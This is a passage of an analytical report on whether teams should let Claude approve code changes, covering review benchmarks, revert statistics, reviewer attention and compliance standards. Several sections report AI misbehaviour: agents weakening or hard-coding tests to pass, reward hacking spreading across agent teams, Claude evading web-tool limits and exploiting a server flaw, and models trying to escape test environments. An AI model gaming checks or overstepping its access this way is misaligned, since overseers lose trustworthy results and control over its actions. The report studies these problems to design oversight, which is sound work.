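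Verification can only remove findings, so it can't reduce the share of bugs that both author and reviewer miss. None of these experiments tested Code Review itself, and most of the models in them are older than those Anthropic now offers.

### When the problem is a habit

So far the concern has been honest mistakes, which the reviewer would report if it noticed them. But the reviewer might also share the bad habits of the Claude that wrote the code. Suppose a test blocks the invoice change, and Claude loosens the test so that the change passes. A second Claude might see this and consider it a reasonable way to finish the job.

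Claude sometimes gets around obstacles that should have stopped it. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. In other cases, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

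These cases are better evidence about Claude as an author than as a reviewer, because Claude was not judging another agent's work in any of the four types Anthropic listed. A failing test also stands between Claude and a finished task, so it is reasonable to expect an occasional workaround in a pull request, but a collection of incidents can't show how often that happens.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic handles a related problem, models trying to break out of a test environment. A classifier watches for these attempts and blocks them before the command runs, rather than relying on the model to reconsider. It also ends the task and alerts a person. On GitHub, a required check that the author can't edit serves a similar purpose.

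*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI agents tolerate one another's shortcuts. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by cheating. Vaid gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

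Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. Code that passed the tests was labelled "accepted" in the record. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

One of the 17 experiments closely resembled code review. An agent running the same model read each submission and decided whether to accept it, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is encouraging for same-model review, because a model that readily cheated as an author still recognised cheating as a reviewer. These cheats were fairly blatant, though, and a test that Claude has quietly loosened could be harder to spot than a program with the expected answer written into it.

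Rejecting the code didn't stop the cheating from spreading. The code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it also cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 did much better. When it could see an accepted cheat, it still followed the rules and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result covers only one Claude model on one kind of task, and Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A team shouldn't assume every Claude model will behave like Opus 5.5.

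A code repository resembles Vaid's shared record in that agents read existing code before they write more, and someone has accepted everything in the main version. If Claude approves a change that hides a failing test, later agents may follow its example. Starting each task in a new session helps only partly. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had first worked with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%. But a fresh agent in a repository would still find the merged code.

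Real projects are less extreme than these experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and few teams keep a test that no correct program can pass. But outdated tests, like the one that still expected the shop's old date format, are common and put an agent in a similar position.

Warnings worked much better before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents went on to cheat if the record had no such label, compared with 82% if it did. Teams that let Claude approve changes to tests should therefore try to catch workarounds before they merge. If one gets through, they should remove it from the code, because a comment explaining that it was wrong may not be enough.

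## How to read the figures on speed and defects

The figures on how Code Review performs in daily use come from Anthropic, and buyers are most likely to hear those about the Claude Code team. Wang reported in October that, from June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled and the share it later had to revert fell by more than 40%. Anthropic quoted both numbers when it released Claude Ship.

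The result is evidence against the fear that, with AI review, a team merging this much faster would get a growing proportion of its changes wrong. It doesn't show that fewer bugs reached users, or how much Claude's review contributed to the result.

### The team behind the result

On the Claude Code team, where Claude writes about 90% of the code, Claude's review is only "one layer of a broader process", as Anthropic put it in the Claude Ship announcement. A team that buys Claude Ship has to supply most of the other layers itself.

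Claude's approval also had a smaller role there than an approval policy can give it. Some low-risk changes needed no approval, but where the rules required a person's approval, an agent's never took its place. The developer paddo points this out in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), which compares Anthropic's process with a home-made one. The period also ended nearly two months before Anthropic released Claude Approvals.

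The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, so it tracks how many people approve each one, how many comments they write and how long the pull request waits for them. It also watches reverts and incidents, because a rise would mean the team had only moved the work from reviewing to repairing. A revert count works as a warning because a sudden jump would be hard to miss, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular review tool catches bugs.

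### Why total reverts can rise while the share falls

The number of reverts is the number of merges multiplied by the share reverted. If merges exactly double and the share reverted falls by exactly 40%, reverts rise by 20%, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. For example, 1,000 merges with 5% reverted give 50 reverts, and 2,000 merges with 3% reverted give 60.

Anthropic's figures are "more than" doubled and "more than" 40%, so the true change could be larger or smaller:

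| Growth in merges | Share falls by 40% | Share falls by 45% | Share falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20% more reverts | 10% more | No change |
| 2.25 times | 35% more | 24% more | 13% more |
| 2.5 times | 50% more | 38% more | 25% more |

Total reverts fell only if the share of changes reverted dropped by more than half. A manager deciding whether the next change is safe to merge needs the share, but customers and the engineer on call are affected by the total.

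The share of merges that are reverted can also fall without any kind of change becoming safer. Suppose the 1,000 merges in June were 800 ordinary changes, of which the team reverted 6%, and 200 trivial ones, of which it reverted 1%. That makes 50 reverts, or 5%. In September the team merges another 800 ordinary changes and 1,200 trivial ones, and reverts each kind at the same rate as before. That makes 60 reverts among 2,000 merges, or 3%. The share fell by 40% only because the team merged many more trivial changes.

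Splitting large changes into small ones can have a similar effect, and AI review may encourage it. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) found that people submitted significantly smaller pull requests after their open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025. A buyer who is told that the share of changes reverted has fallen should ask for the figures by size and type of change.

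### What a revert count leaves out

Teams often repair a bad change without reverting it. If the shop's new date format fails for customers with no country, the developer may leave the change in place and merge a second one that adds the default. The Claude Code team can also turn off a feature's flag, which doesn't count as a revert because the code stays in the main version. Coding agents make a follow-up fix easier to write, so the share of changes reverted could fall partly because teams have less reason to revert.

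Follow-up fixes are common enough to be worth counting. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) summarises work by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code. But when developers do modify agent-written code, they are more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs, which isn't the case for human-written code.

Other bugs take time to appear. When Wang published the result on 15 October, bugs had had 136 days to appear in a change merged on 1 June, but only 15 days in one merged on 30 September. Unless the team counted reverts over the same number of days for every change, September's changes will look somewhat better than they were. The effect may be small, since teams probably make most reverts within days.

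Some flaws take longer to notice because nothing crashes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about worse responses to a change in the default reasoning effort, a caching change that dropped Claude's earlier reasoning, and a change to Claude's instructions meant to make it less wordy. Anthropic had been looking into the reports for about a month, and during that time a count of reverts would have been a poor measure of how users were faring.

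### Whether Claude's review caused the fall

Comparing bug counts from June and September wouldn't isolate the effect of Claude's review, even if the counts were complete. Anthropic's models improved over the summer, so the code may have contained fewer bugs before anyone reviewed it. The team was also working on its other layers. Wang says the team invested heavily in making mistakes quick and easy to undo, which by itself would tend to increase reverts and make the result look worse.

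The share of pull requests that projects revert can vary widely with who wrote them, even when the reviewers stay the same. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests by five coding agents with similar ones by people. Projects reverted 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. The data end in July 2025, and projects may give different agents different work.

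The share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and 新智元 presented this as the reason reverts fell. The dates don't fit that explanation well, because Anthropic had published the company-wide rise by 9 March and one team's reverts began to fall in June. Earlier reviews may have helped, but these two figures aren't enough to establish that.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a better comparison, using data from 802 developers at another company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. This removes the effect of anything that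 changed for everyone at once, such as a new release process.

The company's merges nearly doubled after ten months, but He and colleagues could tie only about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. Revert rates and later fixes stayed flat, so not every fast-growing team should expect the Claude Code team's 40% fall. At a flat revert rate, twice as many merges also means about twice as many reverts. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The study was also more about AI that writes code than AI that approves it.

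Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of AI review on speed. After projects adopted Copilot's reviewer, people's pull requests took less time to review and merge, but those from bots took longer. Submissions rose sharply at first. Later, people submitted fewer while bots kept submitting more, and the maintainers' workload grew. Nearly all the bots did simple, rule-based tasks, such as updating dependencies, so the delay may not apply to changes written by Claude. People still made the final decision, and the researchers measured workload and speed, not bugs.

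A rise in merges doesn't show that the code got better. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) draws on a manual inspection of 717 agent-written pull requests and concludes that merge outcomes reflect both an agent's ability and a project's workflow. A team that stops asking for a colleague's approval on low-risk changes will merge them sooner, regardless of who wrote them or how good they are.

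### What the March figures measure

Anthropic's earlier figures are about Code Review alone. Claude's comments seem to count as substantive. If they do, the share of pull requests with substantive comments was bound to rise once Claude began reviewing nearly everything. Readers can't tell from that share how many of the comments were about bugs that would have reached users, or whether colleagues now comment less.

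Anthropic also gave results by pull request size. Code Review found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. For those under 50 lines, the figures were 31% and 0.5. The 0.5 average must include pull requests with no issues, because otherwise it would be at least 1. So when Code Review found anything in a small pull request, it found about 1.6 issues on average (0.5 ÷ 0.31).

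If both averages were calculated the same way, Code Review found fewer than 0.75 issues per 100 lines in large pull requests and more than one per 100 lines in small ones. Anthropic's figures fit two explanations. Large changes may contain more generated code with few bugs, or Code Review may miss more when there is more to read.

Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings incorrect. This suggests that false alarms were rare, though the count leaves out bad findings that engineers ignored without marking. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. If a set of pull requests contains 100 bugs and a reviewer correctly reports only ten, none of its findings is wrong, but 90 bugs get through.

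In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test on known defects, 78% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. A tool that makes few but mostly useful comments may be pleasant to work with and still be a poor basis for approving code.

In March, a review took about 20 minutes on average and generally cost $15 to $25. InfoQ reported that some developers doubted this would be practical for teams that make many changes. At those prices, the $10,000 in credits for Enterprise customers would pay for roughly 400 to 670 reviews.

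### How many bugs AI reviewers miss

To measure how many bugs a review misses, researchers need code changes with known bugs. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 such changes in a benchmark called CRBugBench. Reviewers had caught some of the bugs before the merge. People had found others afterwards, and the researchers traced each fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug. AI agents then reviewed the original pull requests without being told that they contained bugs. Three AI judges decided whether any of an agent's top five findings matched the known bug.

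These are some of the results for open-source projects:

| Model | Caught, of bugs that reviewers found before the merge | Caught, of bugs that people found after it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

A team that adds Claude to its existing reviews can catch bugs that its reviewers miss, and Opus 5 caught almost two thirds of those. A team that replaces a colleague with Claude can catch such bugs too, but it will miss some that the colleague would have caught. Opus 5 missed about one in five of the bugs that human reviewers caught.

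The benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds, so Opus 5 alone caught 71.9% of all the bugs. Together with the original reviewers, it would have caught 82.1%. Without the human reviewers, 28.1% of the bugs would get through instead of 17.9%. These totals depend on the equal split, which partly reflects how the researchers chose the bugs. The benchmark also can't include bugs that no one has found yet.

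The results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from two private repositories at a large company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. Many buyers of Claude Ship will have similar private code, so their results will probably be closer to these lower ones.

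Yang and colleagues also found that agents missed more bugs in larger changes, which supports the less favorable interpretation of Anthropic's figures by change size. Pull requests that fixed another bug were harder too, perhaps because the agents mainly checked whether the fix worked. Some agents relied on a misleading description or code comment. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much, while instructions that encouraged a single agent to explore more improved it by 5.8% and cost only 10% more. Code Review uses several agents, but this test didn't include it.

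Other benchmarks gave different results. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the best systems found about a third of the known defects, and the paper advises against letting agents decide what merges. But two of the three set-ups it tested couldn't run code or use tools, so they had less information than an agent that can search a whole repository.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models on 265 tasks built from real changes to systems such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. The software around the model also affected the results. Anthropic's Defending Code raised the share caught by 7.7 points, while OpenAI's Codex Security lowered it by 8.3, mostly because it declined to report anything. A buyer therefore can't work out Code Review's miss rate just by knowing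 which model it uses.

In five weeks of logs from daily work, paddo found 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the code counted twice after a payment timed out. But the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 cases. Some of the bugs came from commits made after Claude's review, and paddo didn't check how many of the bugs a second review by Claude would have found. A change can therefore still contain serious bugs after Claude has reviewed it, but these logs can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

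Finding a bug also helps only if somebody fixes it properly. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes an experiment in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The reviewers raised legitimate issues, but the average score didn't change significantly. For a team that uses PR Steward, the number of findings Code Review posts is therefore a poor measure of how much the merged code has improved.

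Anthropic has a more relevant measure. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the score on those tests rises. A buyer should ask Anthropic for that score, because it shows how often the reviewer misses bugs that did real damage.

### Whether a maintainer would merge Claude's code

Approval by Claude would be less risky if the code needed little correction, but passing tests is a poor sign of that. The research organisation METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing solutions that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for a well-known benchmark. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

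Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark around this problem. It tests whether a maintainer would merge an AI agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The agent works alone on a real issue from an open-source project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's own conventions.

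Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. On difficult work, then, even the strongest Claude model available to the public often falls short of what a maintainer would accept. Because FrontierCode uses hard issues, the score doesn't show how often maintainers would reject simple changes, such as spelling corrections.

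FrontierCode tests Claude as an author, but it also suggests that approval can miss changes that work but ignore the project's conventions. Code Review looks by default for bugs that would break production, so such a change could pass the review, get Claude's approval and never be reverted. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) scanned agents' merged bug fixes and found mostly problems of this kind, which make code harder to maintain. They concluded that a successful merge isn't a reliable sign of quality.

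### What a decisive study would measure

In its training material, Anthropic advises teams to compare the defects they catch before merging with those that reach production. This is a much better measure than reverts, but it still needs a comparison group.

A decisive study would take pull requests that a team's policy lets Claude approve and randomly assign each one to Claude or a colleague for approval. Both groups would go through the same tests and release process. Developers shouldn't learn who will review a change until they have opened the pull request, because they may be more careful if they expect a colleague to read it.

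The researchers would then follow every change for the same period, perhaps 90 days. They would count later corrections, disabled flags and incidents as well as reverts, and sort them by severity. The person who judges whether a later correction fixed a bug shouldn't know who approved the original change. The study should also record the hours people spend on review and on repairs, since approval by Claude saves time only if the total falls.

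Such a study needs a large sample of code changes. Suppose 3% of the changes that colleagues approve turn out to be faulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 750 changes in each group. Detecting a rise to 4% would take about 5,300 in each. A team that opens fifteen pull requests a week would need almost two years for the smaller study and more than thirteen for the larger one. Anthropic could collect enough changes for the larger study in four days if even a tenth of the 30,000 daily changes in its monorepo were eligible, but it would then have to wait 90 days for the results.

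## Which changes a person should still approve

Even a conclusive study of defects would only partly settle which changes a person should still approve, because catching bugs is one of five reasons to ask a colleague for approval. The colleague can also judge whether the change should exist, learn how the code works, become answerable for the result, and prevent the author from changing the software alone. Claude's approval can help catch bugs but does little for the other four.

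### What a colleague's approval is for

Claude's approval can replace a person's search for bugs if the policy requires Code Review to pass, though Claude misses some bugs that people catch. A colleague's review is most useful for catching bugs that depend on facts outside the repository. For example, the shop's bank might reject refunds after 90 days, and perhaps only the payments team knows that.

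A change can also be free of bugs and still be a mistake. Suppose a developer asks Claude to add a second currency to the shop's invoices, but a colleague knows that the shop will stop selling abroad in March. Claude can take that into account only if somebody wrote it down where Claude would read it. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to reorganising software development around AI, places the decision about whether to make a change before the coding starts. The product owner, who decides what the product should do, approves a written specification, and Claude then builds from it. If a change instead begins with a request typed into Claude Code, the team may not have asked anyone but the developer whether it should be made.

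Reviews also spread knowledge. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird found that people at Microsoft gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviews also helped colleagues learn the code, keep up with one another's work and find other solutions. Claude posts comments that colleagues could learn from, but nobody has to read them before the change merges.

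Claude's approval also doesn't make anyone answerable. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for companies that handle payment cards, says in its *AI Principles* that AI systems "cannot accept or take on responsibility". If Claude approves a faulty refund calculation, the developer who asked for it and whoever wrote the rule that let Claude approve it are still responsible. The team should record who wrote the rule, because a developer who merged the policy file a year earlier may not realize they are answerable for what Claude approves under it.

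Finally, a second person protects the shop from a dishonest employee, or from a thief who has one employee's password. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) supports separating people's roles because two of them would then have to collude to hide something. Claude approves from its own account and may well notice planted code. But a dishonest developer can run `/code-review` privately and reword the change until it passes, whereas a colleague might report them for trying this.

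### How closely people read what they approve

A colleague who approves without reading provides few of these benefits either. The best-known figures on inattentive approval come from coding tools that ask permission before each action. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reported 97.1% for a week of command-line sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. Another 13.4% of sessions began with the prompts turned off, so the figure excludes the people least interested in them.

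A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who studies every prompt will still accept 99.9% of them. So Anthropic also tested attention directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

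Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had blocked only six of the 116 it let through, so these tired reviewers would have added almost nothing to the automatic check. Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even with those reservations, 13.6% is far too low for the prompts to work as a safeguard.

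Permission prompts are an imperfect guide to code review. A prompt interrupts the person who asked for the work and wants it finished. It shows one command, often with little context, and another may follow a minute later. A pull request usually goes to someone else, who sees the whole change with its test results and can spend ten minutes on it.

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, where they have more to decide. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but people are clearly reading the plans. Giri and Raina similarly say that prompts "only add value when the decision is real". Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all coding work but goes back to checking each step when the work affects other teams, such as when Claude reviews a colleague's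 pull request on Kai's behalf.

Evidence from code review is less alarming but supports the same conclusion. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, reviewers more often approved code without comment as their workload grew, though silence can also mean that the code was fine. PCI DSS describes code review as tiring and recommends reviewing small amounts at a time, monitoring reviewers' workload and giving them applications they know.

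### When the reviewer follows the agent

Even an attentive reviewer may not judge independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts follow an AI agent on questions with more than one reasonable answer. Fifty specialists in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) used Claude Code to analyse an advice programme for farms, then recommended whether a fictional cooperative should expand or end it.

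The analysis involved four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. For each, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

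When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, treats this as a problem for human oversight.

The study has limits. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error. The coin-flip lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect than the leans on method, and that effect wasn't statistically significant. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses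 done with AI and 55% of those done without it, although the group without AI apparently had only about eleven people and wasn't chosen at random.

Reviewers face similar choices. If Claude's description of the invoice change says that "the customer's own format" means the format used in the customer's country, a colleague who reads the description first will probably accept that meaning. The colleague is more likely to notice the other meaning if they read the request and the changed lines before Claude's description and findings. The researchers similarly suggest that the agents could ask for the user's view first or present the strongest case for each option.

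### The argument for letting Claude approve routine changes

The case for delegation has four steps:

1. Most pull requests are routine, and a fault in one of them would do little harm.
2. People pay little attention when they approve routine changes.
3. An approval without attention catches few faults, so a team loses little by leaving it to Claude.
4. Colleagues can spend the time they save on risky changes, where careful reading matters more.

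Anthropic's playbook reserves human review for "regulated and critical code". It argues that when agents multiply a company's output, either changes queue up for review or the company releases code that nobody has reviewed properly.

A person's review is worth more on changes where a fault could do more damage. Suppose one in 100 of the shop's changes, whether to documentation or billing, contains a fault that Claude misses, and a colleague who reads carefully would catch a third of those faults. If fixing a fault costs $100 in documentation and $30,000 in billing, careful reading saves an average of 33 cents per documentation change and $100 per billing change. If the colleague's time costs a dollar a minute, spending 20 minutes on a billing change is worthwhile, but spending even five minutes on a documentation change costs more than it saves.

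Opponents of delegation can reply that inattentive approval is a reason to improve reviewing, not to give it up. A team could ask for smaller pull requests and limit how many each person reviews in a day. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage when asked a question worth answering. This reply is strongest for a small team, which may be able to give every change proper attention. The shop couldn't do that if its developers merged ten times as many changes as now.

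The weakest step in the argument for delegating approval is the claim that developers will spend the saved time reviewing risky changes. A manager may have them use those hours to produce more code instead, and the risky changes would then get no more attention than before. A team that delegates for this reason should check after a month or two whether its developers spend longer reviewing billing and login changes than they used to.

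### The argument for keeping a person on every change

The case against also has four steps:

1. Before Claude can approve routine changes, somebody has to decide which changes are routine.
2. Every practical way of deciding, whether by file path, size or a model's opinion, will sometimes put a dangerous change among the routine ones.
3. Small changes can do great harm.
4. Colleagues who stop reading ordinary changes lose their familiarity with the code, so they become worse at judging the risky ones.

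Anthropic's one-line authentication bug and Rewind's twelve-line database migration are convincing examples of the third step. But Anthropic's example also supports the other side, because Claude caught the bug. Requiring a person to approve every short change doesn't ensure that they will notice its flaws.

Supporters of delegation can also reply that somebody decides what is routine even without a policy. A busy colleague who skims one pull request and studies the next has made that decision, possibly in seconds, without recording it. A written rule lets the team discuss the decision once and correct it later. But a bad rule leads to the same mistake every time. If the shop's rule misclassifies tax tables as documentation, Claude can approve every faulty tax table until somebody notices, whereas a series of distracted colleagues would probably catch one of them.

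The loss of familiarity is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. PCI DSS advises giving reviewers applications they already know, which assumes that familiarity helps. A colleague who hasn't read the refund code for six months will need longer to judge a change to it, and may therefore trust Claude's explanation more. Developers also learn code by writing and repairing it, as supporters can point out, but they do less of both where Claude writes most of the code and PR Steward does much of the repairing. The shop could have each developer read a few merged changes every week, chosen for what developers can learn from them.

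The disagreement is mostly about whether a team can tell in advance which changes can do only limited harm. This is possible for some folders, such as `docs/`, where a bad change normally does no worse than mislead a reader until someone corrects the page. It isn't possible for `src/` as a whole, because the same folder may hold both a button's colour and the code that decides who can log in. Delegation is therefore easier to defend when the location of a change limits its possible damage than when Claude has to recognise the danger in each case.

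### Approving a rule and sampling its results

If the shop lets Claude approve documentation changes, its people still oversee them. They decide beforehand which changes Claude may approve and on what conditions, and Claude applies that rule to each pull request. Afterwards, somebody reads a random sample of the merged changes and narrows the rule if too many are faulty.

Sampling catches common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose a colleague reads 60 randomly chosen changes and recognises every fault in them. If 5% of all the changes approved under the rule are faulty, the colleague has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are faulty, the chance falls to about 45%. Missing a 1% fault rate hardly matters when the faults are broken links, but it could be disastrous when they are in the login system.

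Sampling also comes after the merge, so a fault may already have reached customers. The shop can correct a help page within minutes, but it can't take back a customer list that a login bug exposed. Changes that are hard to undo need a person's approval before the merge, even if Claude's record on them looks good.

The shop should pick the changes to read at random, because colleagues tend to choose the ones that look interesting. When colleagues take turns reading, they also regain some of the shared knowledge that the shop loses when Claude approves changes. The shop should name one person who is responsible for the rule and can suspend it without calling a meeting.

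Anthropic recommends that a person review even some individual actions. When it introduced auto mode, it reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who already checked every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

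### Rules that require a second person

Some companies can't decide for themselves which changes a person must approve, because a customer, a card company or an auditor expects them to follow a standard. PCI DSS covers custom software on systems that handle payment card data or connect to those that do. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), version 4.0.1 was still the published version in June and July 2026. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary framework that helps users judge how well software makers protect their software from tampering. Only the highest of the four levels in SLSA's *Source* requirements calls for two people to review changes.

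| Requirement | Wording | Could Claude satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 6.2.3, code review | "manual or automated processes, or a combination of both" | Possibly, through Code Review |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1, if people do the review | "individuals other than the originating code author" | No |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1, if people do the review | "Reviewed and approved by management prior to release" | No |
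| PCI DSS 6.5.1, control of changes | "Documented change approval by authorized parties" | Probably not alone |
| SLSA Source Level 4 | "agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission" | No |

Under PCI DSS, Code Review could count as the automated review in requirement 6.2.3 if it checks the code against the company's secure coding guidelines and looks for vulnerabilities, and if the team corrects what it finds before release. An approval that Claude posts under a rule with no review wouldn't meet that requirement, because nothing has examined the code.

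The requirement is stricter if people do the reviewing. The reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the author, and a third person, a manager, must approve the change before release. "Manager" here means anyone the company has formally made responsible for releases, so a small shop could appoint a senior developer.

The company also has to control how changes reach production, whoever reviews the code. Requirement 6.5.1 requires documented approval by authorized parties, and 6.5.4 requires roles to be separated so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Small teams in which one person does several jobs can meet 6.5.4 with extra procedures that show who is accountable.

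In its non-binding AI guidance, the council says that an AI system shouldn't give management-level approval and that no company should automate the whole path from writing code to releasing it. AI may inform a person's decision and act once the person has made it. The council accepts that a responsible person might approve software patches for anything from a single system to a whole class of systems, depending on the risk.

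A company could argue that its approval policy works the same way, because a named manager approves a class of changes and Claude checks that each change belongs to it. The comparison isn't exact, since the guidance is about installing patches and the policy is about accepting new code. An assessor might accept the argument for a change to the colour of a checkout button but reject it for a change to the code that processes card numbers. The company should get its assessor's answer in writing before it switches the policy to `enforce`.

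SLSA is less ambiguous, defining a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. If Claude approves a developer's change, only one trusted person has been involved. If the developer uses `/ship` and a colleague approves the result, there are two, even though Claude wrote the code. If Claude opens the pull request from its own account, two people have to review it. They must review the final version, including any repair that PR Steward pushes after they first approve.

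SLSA allows an organisation to give a "trusted robot" a standing exception, and mentions Dependabot, which updates dependencies, as an example. The exception appears under the heading of contributions that robots make, so it may not cover Claude approving a person's work. SLSA also requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code, and a developer who can merge changes to the approval policy without a colleague could change what Claude approves. The safer reading is that a team using Claude's approval in place of a colleague's can claim Level 3 at most for that branch.

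### The approval each kind of change needs

The following table is a starting point for a team like the shop, provided that the team's tests are a required check and GitHub enforces the policy. In the table, "a colleague" means someone other than the author. If PCI DSS or another standard requires more, the standard takes precedence.

| Change | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Claude, with a sample for people to read later | Mistakes are usually visible and easy to correct. Pages about prices, refunds or security need a colleague, because customers act on them |
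| Test data | Claude, if Code Review passes | Customers never see it, but a developer may copy in real personal data |
| Tests | A colleague | A weakened test lets bugs through in every later change, and an agent that wants its checks to pass may weaken one |
| Dependencies | A colleague | One line can bring in a package that nobody on the team has read, and it looks much like a routine update |
| Authentication | A colleague who knows the login system | One wrong line can expose every account, and a revert doesn't recover stolen data |
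| Billing | A colleague from the payments team, plus a second for refunds and payouts | An error repeats with every order, and a second person makes fraud harder |
| CI | A colleague who is a code owner | An edit can switch off tests for everyone or expose the keys used for releases |
| Agent instructions | A colleague | They influence all the code that agents write afterwards, and they change so rarely that reviewing them takes little time |

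## How to test AI approval before relying on it

After a team decides which changes Claude may approve, it still doesn't know how often Claude would approve a faulty change to the team's code. Observe mode lets the team find out before Claude approves anything, and Anthropic recommends that most customers start in this mode. A team with 20 eligible changes a week needs 15 weeks to show that fewer than 1% of Claude's approvals would be bad.

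### What to look at before each step

On its product page, Anthropic advises teams to add one agent at a time, starting on one repository:

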